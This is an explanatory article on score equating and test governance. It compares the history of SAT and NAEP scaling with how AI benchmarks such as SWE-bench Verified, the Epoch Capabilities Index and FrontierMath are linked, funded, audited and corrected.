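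The school studies also looked mainly for errors that raise scores, but coding benchmarks have large errors in both directions. Suppose a model can solve 80 per cent of a benchmark's tasks, but strict tests reject some of its correct repairs and lower its score by 15 points, while leaked answers raise it by 10. It scores 75 per cent, close to the true figure. If the benchmark's owner stops the leaks, the score falls to 65, and if the owner corrects the tests instead, it rises to 90, although the model's ability has not changed in either case. A buyer would mainly worry about the leaks, but for OpenAI's original purpose, deciding whether a model was dangerously capable, the strict tests were the greater risk.

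OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings of every task they checked in 2024, but as Ganhotra notes, it did not publish the task-by-task findings of either audit in 2026. Outsiders therefore know that 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, but they can identify only the few published as examples. With a full list, anyone who has a model's task-by-task results could recalculate its score without the faulty tasks.

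## Comparing scores when the questions change

Replacing a benchmark's tasks causes more trouble than removing the faulty ones. When developers moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, the best score dropped sharply, and nobody could say which score on Pro was equivalent to an 80 on Verified. New questions protect a test from leaks and from practice on known questions, but old and new scores can't be compared unless someone works out how to convert them.

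Starting in 1926, the College Board set the average SAT score at 500 every year, however able that year's candidates were (Dorans, 2002, *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*). Colleges therefore couldn't meaningfully compare a 550 from one year with a 550 from another, but few people wanted to. In 1938 the Board began giving the test twice a year and still set the average at 500 each time, so a candidate who took it with a stronger group got a lower score for the same work. In 1940 it put the April and June verbal tests on one scale by using questions that appeared in both.

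### How equating works

Equating converts scores on one form to the scale of another so that people can use them interchangeably. In the simplest design, the same test-takers sit both forms. A score on the new form then corresponds to the old score that lies equally far from the average, measured in standard deviations:

y = mean(Y) + [sd(Y)/sd(X)] × [x − mean(X)].

Here x is a score on the new form X, y is the matching score on the old form Y, and sd is the standard deviation. Suppose the same models average 80 on an old benchmark, with a standard deviation of 6, and 50 on its replacement, with a standard deviation of 12. A new score of 62 is one standard deviation above average, so it corresponds to

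80 + (6/12) × (62 − 50) = 86.

Adding the 30-point difference between the averages would give 92. That is too high because the same models' scores are spread twice as widely on the new benchmark, so each new point equals half an old one.

The formula fails near the top of the scale, because any score above 90 on the new benchmark converts to more than the old benchmark's maximum of 100. Testing agencies can avoid impossible results by matching percentiles instead. If a tenth of models score at least 70 on the new benchmark and a tenth score at least 88 on the old one, a 70 corresponds to an 88. But this method requires many more test-takers, and it still can't distinguish between models that got the same score on the old benchmark.

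Schools can rarely make the same pupils sit two forms of a test, so they usually compare the forms using anchor items, which are questions given with both. Suppose last year's pupils averaged 28 out of 40 on a state test, and this year's averaged 26 on a new form. Both groups also answered the same ten anchor items, which didn't count towards their scores. Last year's pupils got 6 of them right on average, and this year's got 6.5. If the anchors represent the whole test, half a point out of 10 is equivalent to 2 points out of 40, so this year's pupils would have averaged about 30 on the old form. They averaged 26 on the new form, so it must be about 4 points harder, and the state should count a 26 on it as a 30.

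Now suppose the anchors had leaked, and without the leak this year's pupils would have got only 6 right. The new form would then be just 2 points harder, and the state would be giving every pupil 2 points too many, even if all 40 questions that counted were new and secret.

### Putting items and test-takers on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) extends this idea by estimating the difficulty of each item separately. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

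P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

θ is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. The item's discrimination, a, determines how quickly the chance rises with ability. If a test-taker's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance of success is 73 per cent when a is 1 and 88 per cent when a is 2.

With this statistical model, researchers can compare test-takers who have no items in common. Suppose model A solves 73 per cent of a set of items with difficulty 0, and model B solves 50 per cent of a set with difficulty 2. If a is 1 for all the items, A's ability is 1 and B's is 2, so B is stronger despite its lower score. To make this comparison, researchers need to know that the second set is 2 units harder, which they can learn only from anchor items or test-takers who attempted both sets.

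NAEP adopted IRT in the 1980s for this reason. It had originally published the percentage of pupils who answered each question correctly, with no overall score (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). After each round, NAEP released some questions and never used them again, so the trend lines for those questions ended, and fewer and fewer secret questions remained from the early years. IRT's common scale let NAEP retire questions and add new ones without losing the trend.

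### When two scores are interchangeable

A formula can convert any set of scores into any other, even shoe sizes into reading scores. Converting scores counts as equating only if both tests measure the same construct with similar reliability and the formula is the same for different groups of test-takers.

The College Board broke the first condition in 1940, when it linked June's mathematics test to June's verbal test. Dorans points out that this did not equate June's mathematics test with April's, and that links between verbal and mathematics scores differ for men and women. In his figures for students who graduated in 1990, women averaged 454 in mathematics and 417 in verbal, and men averaged 497 and 427. Using these averages and each group's standard deviations, the linear formula converts a mathematics score of 450 to a verbal score of 413 with the women's results but 384 with the men's.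 Neither is correct, because a mathematics score has no single equivalent in verbal ability.

Reliability matters because luck affects scores more on a short test. A pupil who could answer 60 per cent of the domain has about a 13 per cent chance of getting at least 28 out of 40 right, but about a 38 per cent chance of getting at least 7 out of 10. If the pass mark is 70 per cent, a weak pupil is better off taking the short test and a strong pupil the long one, and no conversion between the scores can make both pupils indifferent to which test they take.

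Looser links, such as the conversion tables between the SAT and the ACT, can still be useful even though the tests differ in content. But such links can go out of date. In *NAEP Trends*, Beaton and Chromy (2010) put NAEP's main test and its separate long-term trend test on a common scale by matching their averages and standard deviations at the start of the series, which was 1990 for mathematics. Fourth-graders on the main test then gained an average of 1.48 points a year, while 9-year-olds on the trend test gained 0.78. After ten years, the original conversion would have been off by about 7 points.

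Testing a grade in one case and an age group in the other could explain part of that difference but not all of it, because the gap remained when Beaton and Chromy looked only at 9-year-olds in fourth grade. In reading, they found no significant difference between the two trends, so a link that works in one subject may fail in another.

### A fall in reading scores that nobody believed

NAEP's 1986 reading results show how a small change in a test can look like a change in pupils. The scores of 17-year-olds fell so sharply from 1984 that Haertel writes the drop was not credible. Nine-year-olds also did worse, while 13-year-olds did slightly better. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's director called the results "a real mystery" and that they were apparently the first such abnormal results in the program's 18 years.

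The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the assessment, held back the results and looked for a mistake. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out an effect from the many small changes ETS had made to the assessment, and they did not have the data to estimate its size.

The Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. The panel found that pupils in 1986 had taken the test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more background questions, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). Their scores were also much more spread out. The panel thought the testing changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected the 1984 results were too high, because tougher graduation rules might have led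 more weak 17-year-olds to drop out before the test.

One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She thought the fall was real and that schools had caused it, partly by teaching less phonics. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a large drop in two years.

NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to settle the matter. Its second technical report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its earlier level by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The original results probably showed a much larger drop because ETS had put the 1984 questions in a different context. The recovery also counts against Chall's explanation, since a lasting change in teaching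 should have had a lasting effect.

Haertel later attributed much of the anomaly to questions that had moved within the test booklets and to the influence of neighbouring questions. The IRT formula shows how this can mislead. Suppose pupils of ability 0.5 answer anchor items of difficulty 0, with a equal to 1, and get 62 per cent right. If the same items, with the same wording, come later in the booklet, when pupils are tired, their difficulty might rise to 0.2 and the success rate fall to 57 per cent. Analysts who still assume a difficulty of 0 will conclude that ability has fallen to 0.3.

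The investigators never fully explained the 1986 results, and NAEP left them out of its reading trend. The best-known advice in the report by Zwick and colleagues was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new items to measure long-term trends only after those items had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### Bridge studies and the long-term trend test

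NAEP could not follow that advice completely, because it also had to keep up with changes in schools and the law. When it changes its procedures, it usually runs a bridge study, in which comparable samples of pupils take the test under the old and new procedures in the same year. Any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the procedures, because the two groups have the same ability on average.

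Sometimes the difference is small enough to ignore, and sometimes NAEP can correct for it by adjusting the scale. In 2004 it could do neither for the long-term trend test. The new procedures allowed extra help for pupils with disabilities, so schools excluded fewer of them. NAEP also dropped "I don't know" as an answer and stopped using tapes to pace pupils through the questions. Haertel gives the results for 9-year-olds in reading:

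| | Old procedures | New procedures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 219 | 216 | −3 |
| 90th percentile | 264 | 263 | −1 |
| 10th percentile | 169 | 162 | −7 |

Adding 3 points to every new score would have corrected the average but left the weakest pupils' scores 4 points too low and the strongest pupils' 2 points too high. NAEP therefore published both sets of results and started a new trend line. It compares earlier years with the average of 219 and later years with the average of 216, so a later average of 220 would mean a gain of 4 points rather than 1.

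The long-term trend test began as a bridge between the old and new versions of NAEP. When ETS redesigned NAEP in the 1980s, it kept a smaller assessment that followed the old methods, so that people could still compare pupils with those of the early 1970s. New content frameworks for the main test in the early 1990s separated the two tests permanently. According to NAEP, the long-term trend test is meant to measure progress over time, while the main test is meant to reflect current content and methods.

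Keeping a test the same also causes problems. The first NAEP mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included slide-rule calculations, and the reading objectives mentioned library card catalogues. A question about a card catalogue would be harder for pupils today even if they read just as well. Haertel argues that using the same forms throughout the 1990s made the trend test increasingly obsolete and may have impaired its ability to measure change. NAEP has dropped the science trend because too much of its content was out of date. Since 2004 it has been able to replace old reading and mathematics items with new ones that measure the same objectives.

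The separate test is also easy to cut when budgets shrink. After two postponements, the governing board voted in April 2025 to drop the assessment planned for 2029, according to K-12 Dive. According to National Assessment Governing Board minutes (2026), members were to receive confidential results from the 2025 assessment at their May 2026 meeting, before publication.

Errors also accumulate across links. If each year's link adds an independent error of 1 point, a comparison across 16 links has a typical error of √16, or 4 points. Kim, Gao and Kim (2021) raise a related concern that the items on a licensing exam may slowly change in difficulty. One remedy is to give an old form again and compare the results directly, without the intermediate links. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, gave a 2005 SAT form again in 2010 and found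 at most a moderate upward drift in the reading and mathematics scales.

### Recentering the SAT

The College Board had kept the SAT scale fixed since the early 1940s so that scores on new forms would be comparable with scores on old ones. The scale was still based on 10,654 students who had taken the test in April 1941, most of them applicants to a small group of selective colleges. By 1990, more than a million students in each graduating class were taking the test, averaging 422 in verbal and 475 in mathematics. Scores from different forms were still comparable, but people no longer understood what they meant.

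Education Week reported in 1994 that many people took a score under 500 to be below average and thought a 450 in mathematics was as good as a 450 in verbal. A student with both scores might therefore divide study time equally even though mathematics needed more attention. At the top of the verbal scale, a perfect paper on some forms should have converted to only 760 or 770, but the Board always awarded it an 800, so a student who left out one of the 85 questions could lose 30 or 40 points.

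In April 1995 the Board replaced the 1941 group with about 1,052,000 students who graduated in 1990. It matched each old score to a percentile in this group, fitted the percentiles to a bell curve, and set the new average at 500 and the standard deviation at 110. The table shows the lowest old and new scores that put a student in each part of the 1990 group.

| Part of the 1990 group | Old verbal | Old mathematics | New score in either subject |
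|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 570 | 650 | 640 |
| Top 25 per cent | 500 | 560 | 570 |
| Top half | 420 | 470 | 500 |
| Top 90 per cent | 280 | 310 | 360 |

The student with 450 in both subjects would now have about 520 or 530 in verbal and 480 in mathematics. This can change how people see whole groups. Women's median scores rose from 410 to 500 in verbal and from 450 to 480 in mathematics, so mathematics went from looking like their stronger subject to looking like their weaker one. Their answers had not changed, and neither had the order of students in each subject, apart from ties due to rounding.

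The Board published tables for converting old scores to new ones. Because the mathematics conversion was not linear, converting a group's average score would not give the average of its converted scores, so the Board needed separate tables for group averages. Researchers could use these tables to continue the trend, which the public could not do when Illinois changed its cut scores without releasing comparable figures.

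Critics still accused the Board of "dumbing down the test", although the questions were as difficult as before. Dorans, who was a statistician at ETS, admits that some of his colleagues objected to keeping the familiar range of 200 to 800, because a scale should normally get new numbers when its meaning changes. He accepted the compromise because he expected the confusion to pass. The Board marked new scores with an R until 2001. His colleagues had a point, because anyone who missed the R would have seen a typical verbal score rise suddenly by 70 or 80 points.

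### One scale for many benchmarks

AI benchmarks quickly stop being useful, so measuring a trend over more than a few years requires combining several of them. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

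The index applies the IRT formula to whole benchmarks rather than single items. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, which plays the part of an item's discrimination. A computer estimates all three sets of values together, looking for those that best reproduce the observed scores.

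Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the first has a difficulty of 130. A model that scores 73 per cent on the first must have a capability of 140. If the same model scores 27 per cent on the second, the second must have a difficulty of 150. A newer model that scores 50 per cent on the second benchmark therefore has a capability of 150, even if nobody ran it on the first. In practice, one shared model is far too few to link the benchmarks, because the slopes are also unknown and each score contains some error.

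The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, multiplied by the slope, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the College Board set its scale using the students of 1941 and later those of 1990. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a value on the index means nothing by itself and is useful only for comparing models.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows why benchmarks need separate slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the same scale can expect its WeirdML score to rise from 39 to 59 per cent and its ARC-AGI score from 25 to 72 per cent. Someone who compared the raw gains would think the model had improved more than twice as much at ARC-AGI's tasks as at WeirdML's.

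Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known faults in the items. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25 per cent, so a score of 70 becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the example of FrontierMath v1, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with an error rate of 43 per cent. Dividing its scores by 0.57 makes 57 per cent count as full marks. This adjustment works only if models fail the faulty items. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's estimated maximum was 83.6 per cent, so the same adjustment would have given it 112 per cent.

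### How well the index predicts

Ho and colleagues checked whether a single capability value could reproduce benchmark scores. It accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. This is a weak test because they had estimated the capabilities from the same scores.

They then compared the index with the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. They fitted the relation on about 60 per cent of the models and used the rest to check it. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62 per cent, and SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath did better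 than the index, at 97 per cent, but only about ten models had both results. The index therefore contains information that most single benchmarks lack, at least about the kinds of tasks in the time-horizon data.

Researchers can also use a long trend to test whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards, on the original version of the scale. But when they tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The time-horizon data show a similar change in 2024, which makes it more likely that the acceleration is real.

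"Twice as fast" also depends on the scale. The index's formula assumes that a rise from 130 to 140 is equal to one from 140 to 150, but another reasonable curve could stretch one end of the scale. That would keep the models in the same order but might change the date or size of the acceleration.

### Where the links between benchmarks are weak

Linking a new benchmark to an old one can carry over the old one's contamination. In the earlier example, models averaged 80 on the old benchmark and 50 on the new one. Suppose leaked items account for 5 points of that 80, while the new benchmark is clean. Without the leaks, a new score of 62 would correspond to 81 rather than 86. The link would therefore add 5 points to every later model's score on the old scale, even if the model had never seen a leaked item. The new benchmark would rank the models fairly, but the long-term trend would still include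 the old inflation.

School testing agencies look for anchors that have changed more than the rest. In 1994, NAEP treated three of its 195 long-term reading items as new because they no longer seemed to work as before. A benchmark's owner could drop an item that suddenly becomes much easier for models than others that were originally just as hard. But if most of the anchors leaked together, none would stand out, and the higher scores would look like progress. Even this limited check isn't possible for the index, because Ho and colleagues had only average scores for many benchmarks.

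A single capability value also hides differences between developers. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted, while several Claude models scored lower. Linking the two benchmarks using only Claude models would therefore give a different conversion than using only Gemini models, just as men's and women's results gave different conversions between mathematics and verbal scores.

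Ho and colleagues chose one dimension for simplicity, and it predicts most scores well. But they cite an analysis of essentially the same data that found a second pattern, called "Claudiness", of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. One dimension is therefore a reasonable summary of general progress, but a poor basis for converting a coding score into a vision score. In *Assessment of the Dimensionality of NAEP Year 15 Reading Data*, Zwick (1986) used four methods to check whether one dimension fitted pupils' answers to NAEP reading questions. One method was to examine the correlations between items, which researchers can't calculate from benchmark averages.

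The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both in the index, it would count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions. Many of the outside scores in the index also come from different harnesses, and much smaller changes in how pupils took the test caused the reading anomaly.

Perhaps the most common difficulty is that too few models have scores on both versions of a test. Raschka (2026) keeps an online gallery of 110 language models and lists versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index separately, because a difference between their scores may reflect new tests as well as better models. On 2 November 2026, only 15 of the 110 models had a total score on version 5.0, so at most 15 could be used to link the two versions.

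For scores that follow a bell curve, the standard error of the linear conversion is approximately

√{s²(1 − r)[2 + (1 + r)z²] / n},

where n is the number of models that took both versions, s is the standard deviation on the old one, r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and z is how many standard deviations the new score lies from the average. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.8 and the old standard deviation of 6, the error is about 1 point for an average model. For a model that scores 74 on the new benchmark, two standard deviations above average, it is about 2 points. The conversion is least accurate for the best models, whose scores often differ by less than that.

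The models tested on both benchmarks must also score within the useful range of each. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score zero on FrontierMath, so their scores can't be used to measure how hard it is. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so on that benchmark the range covers about 21 points of capability, roughly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about a year later. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet.

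Evaluators can solve this problem more easily than schools can. They can run last year's models on this year's benchmark with the same harness, and include models from several developers to see whether the conversion differs between developers. They need to do this while the old benchmark still separates the models and developers still offer those models.

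## Who owns, checks and repairs the test

Running last year's models on this year's benchmark costs money, and no developer gains much by paying for it. A test needs many tasks like this for as long as people rely on it. For NAEP, federal law assigns most of them to the Governing Board and the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), an agency within the Education Department. For AI benchmarks, they usually fall to the benchmark's creators, and sometimes nobody does them.

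| Job | NAEP | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing items | Contractors supervised by NCES; the Board has the final say on every item | The creators, or experts they hire |
| Keeping items secure | NCES | The owner, if the items are private at all |
| Fixing errors | NCES and its contractors | The owner, outside researchers or a developer |
| Setting rules for use | The Board, for reporting results and defining "proficient" | Usually nobody, though leaderboards have entry rules |
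| Checking validity | NCES, the Board and outside evaluators | Outside researchers, if they choose to |
| Publishing changes | NCES and the Board | The owner, in version notes |
| Deciding when to stop | The Board, except for tests that Congress requires | The owner, or developers who stop reporting the score |

### How NAEP divides the work

NCES's *Organization and Governance* explains that NCES develops NAEP, gives it to pupils and reports the results. The Governing Board chooses the subjects and dates, decides what each test should cover, and sets achievement levels such as "proficient". The Secretary of Education appoints the Board's members, but the Board sets policy independently.

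According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Governing Board Legislative Roles and Responsibilities* (2024), the Board adopts a framework and specifications for the test before NCES has contractors write a new mathematics question to fit them. The Board can still reject the question. NCES keeps the question secure and must consult the Board before publishing it.

This means the people who calculate the results can't improve them by redefining "proficient". In Illinois, by contrast, the state board that oversees the schools also lowered the cut scores.

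The law also provides a check on the Board. NAEP's achievement levels have had "trial" status since the early 1990s, and the head of NCES can remove that label only after an independent evaluation finds the levels reasonable, valid and informative. People have quoted the levels throughout that time, so the label has done little to limit their use.

Private contractors such as ETS, Westat and Pearson do most of the practical work on NAEP, and NCES needs its own experts to supervise them. AEI's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress Recompete* (2024) used NAEP as an example of poor federal contracting.

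### The cuts of 2025

NCES's staff fell from 104 in January 2025 to 12 a year later, according to *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Education Department also canceled 108 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, NCES's parent body, without consulting the institute's acting director. The institute later had to reinstate, renegotiate or replace some of them. It also hired at least nine people for skills it found it lacked, at least seven of them former employees whom the department had laid off.

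Martin and Guaglianone (2025) reported in *‘At what point does it break?’* that only one of NCES's psychometricians, the specialists who check that questions are fair and accurate, kept their job. The Governing Board lent NCES five of its staff. NAEP costs about $190 million a year, most of it for work that NCES staff must supervise.

The cuts also weakened the separation of roles. The Board, which sets NAEP's policy, was now supplying staff to NCES, which carries it out. Since July 2025 one official has been acting head of both NCES and its parent institute. The administration had dismissed the previous commissioner, Peggy Carr, two years before her term ended. Current and former officials told KQED that her dismissal delayed the 2024 science results, because a commissioner has to approve them before release. The Board's spokesman denied this.

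NCES lost much of what its departing staff knew. Grim, Snyder and Arora (2026), in *No One to Hand It To*, surveyed 91 former NCES employees and received 71 replies. More than two-thirds of the respondents had knowledge that at most one or two colleagues shared. The department disabled their accounts after ten days' notice, which left them little time to write anything down, and they often had no successor to write it for. The researchers were not neutral, since some of their colleagues had lost jobs at NCES and answered the survey. But the rehiring documented by GAO is good evidence that NCES had lost skills it needed.

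NAEP has continued, although an NCES employee told K-12 Dive that the administration had cut work needed for the test's move to new technology, which depends on bridge studies. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026) reports that the 2026 assessment finished on schedule in March, on schools' own devices, and that bridge studies were still planned. The results are due in early 2027.

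This is reassuring about 2026 but less so about later years. Marty West, the Board's vice chair, told Michigan Public (2025) that preparation for the 2026 tests had begun up to five years earlier. NCES therefore did much of that work while it still had its staff. The new staff will have a harder job if they get a result as puzzling as the 1986 reading scores.

The Board also cancelled about a dozen planned tests, including fourth-grade science and twelfth-grade US history. West said this was not very unusual, since the old schedule required more money than Congress was providing. He told Education Week that the Board was responding to "clear signals from the administration" to spend less. A public testing program can therefore drop a subject for budget reasons, even if nobody thinks the questions have stopped working.

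### Owners that earn money from their tests

The College Board and ETS are non-profit organisations, but both depend on income from tests. The College Board owns the SAT and the AP exams, and ETS owns the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. When the College Board raised AP pass rates, it decided on the change, collected the evidence for it and defended the result. It also had a financial interest, because schools and families are more likely to pay for an exam that pupils expect to pass. This doesn't prove that the new standard is wrong, but no outside body had to approve it, and colleges that disagree with it can only refuse to give credit for the scores.

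England gives that power to a regulator. Several exam boards compete to sell schools the GCSE exams that pupils take at 16, and a board could attract customers by marking more generously. Ofqual, a government department independent of ministers, sets rules for the boards, compares their grading standards and can fine them. It fined the OCR board £175,000 because a question in a 2017 English literature paper put Tybalt, a character in *Romeo and Juliet*, in the wrong family. In 2019 it fined another board, AQA, £350,000 because examiners had rechecked their own marking when schools appealed. AI benchmarks have no regulator that could fine their owners for a wrong answer key.

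American testing relies more on professional rules. Three associations of researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014. Under these rules, a test's publisher has to say which conclusions the scores support and provide evidence for them. Anyone who uses the scores for a different purpose has to provide evidence that supports that use. Schools should not base a major decision about a pupil on one test score alone, and officials who require a test should monitor its effects.

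Under the same rules, a company that chose a customer-service model by its SWE-bench score would have to show that skill at repairing programs predicts good customer service. The associations can't punish a school district that ignores the *Standards*, but courts and federal reviewers use them to judge tests. Companies have no guidelines of similar standing for using benchmark scores.

### Who pays for AI benchmarks

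The table compares the main kinds of benchmark owner.

| Owner | Main income | Access to private items | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic authors, such as SWE-bench's | Research grants and universities | Usually no private items | Often left to others |
| Scale AI | Sales of data and services to AI developers | Scale AI keeps part of SWE-Bench Pro private | No apparent reply to OpenAI's audit |
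| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and commissioned work | Depends on each benchmark's owner | Publishes the changes to its indexes |
| Epoch AI | Donations and commissioned work | OpenAI can see most of FrontierMath | Released a corrected version in 2026 |
| LMArena | Investors and paid evaluations | No fixed items; developers receive some user data | Changed its rules after criticism |
| MLCommons | Mostly members' fees | Keeps half of its safety prompts hidden | Members review one another's speed results |
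| Government institutes | Taxes | Keep sensitive tests private | Publish some testing software for others to correct |

Academic authors have the least to gain from making a developer's model look good, but they also have the least money for maintenance. Universities reward researchers for publishing new benchmarks rather than correcting old ones. Outsiders have therefore done much of the repair work, as when Gema's team rechecked MMLU.

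Scale AI has staff and money, but it sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. In 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of it. LMArena began as a university project and raised $100 million from investors in 2025. It now sells evaluations to developers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy when it sets rules, such as how many variants they can test in private.

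MLCommons, a consortium of chip makers, AI companies and universities, uses its members' rivalry to check results from MLPerf, its benchmark of how fast computer systems run AI. Before MLCommons publishes the results, the companies that submitted them can inspect and challenge one another's submissions. Nvidia's competitors have a strong reason to find mistakes in Nvidia's results, and they have less reason to object to a rule that helps every member but harms the public.

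Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, don't need developers' money, but they need access to unreleased models, which developers have mostly given voluntarily. An institute that published harsh results might get less access next time. These institutes mainly test for dangers rather than run public leaderboards, so their work can't replace a standard benchmark of mathematics or coding.

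Independent evaluators depend on developers for money too. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it raised $10.3 million in 2025. xAI and Google DeepMind paid it to evaluate their models' mathematics, and Google DeepMind commissioned the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists much larger donations, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Outsiders can at least see who made these payments. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath drew criticism because outsiders did not know about it at first.

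### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems written with more than 60 mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). The problems could take a specialist hours or days, and no leading model solved more than 2 per cent of them. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

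OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but its contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. OpenAI then reported that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed the funding but not the terms of access.

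Epoch AI disclosed the terms of its FrontierMath agreement with OpenAI in January 2025, after contributors and researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see every problem and solution, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI was going to hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

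Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was involved. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them, but its director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only those who asked.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. But that agreement would not have stopped it from using the problems to choose between versions of a model, or to decide which kinds of mathematics to train a model on. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he added that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

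In April 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems for its own test, which weakens this result as evidence against the company.

The economist Paul Romer thought the held-out set was inadequate. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would still own and see the questions, so it could have its own mathematicians solve them. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Epoch AI later came closer to that with Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of those problems from OpenAI.

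Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and those it did not.

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the available problems in Tiers 1–3 but worse on them in Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. This argues against a large advantage from memorised solutions, but the comparison can't detect a small one. In Tiers 1–3 the standard error of the difference is

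√(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) = 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points. By the usual 95 per cent rule, the gap would have to be almost 15 points to count as significant. A held-out set of 53 problems is enough to expose a model that has memorised most of the answers, but not one that has gained 5 points.

### The errors in FrontierMath

Faulty problems turned out to distort FrontierMath scores more than OpenAI's access had been shown to. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious. Models had by then solved 57 per cent of the problems at least once, so Epoch AI concluded that many of the rest were still too hard for them.

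In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the whole set, and Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Now in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
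| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The review therefore changed or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42 per cent). That is eight times the error rate estimated in 2024, and almost exactly the share of problems that no model had solved by October 2025. Models may have solved some faulty problems, for example by making the same mistake as the problem's author, but errors in the answer key probably explain much of what had looked like the limit of their mathematical ability.

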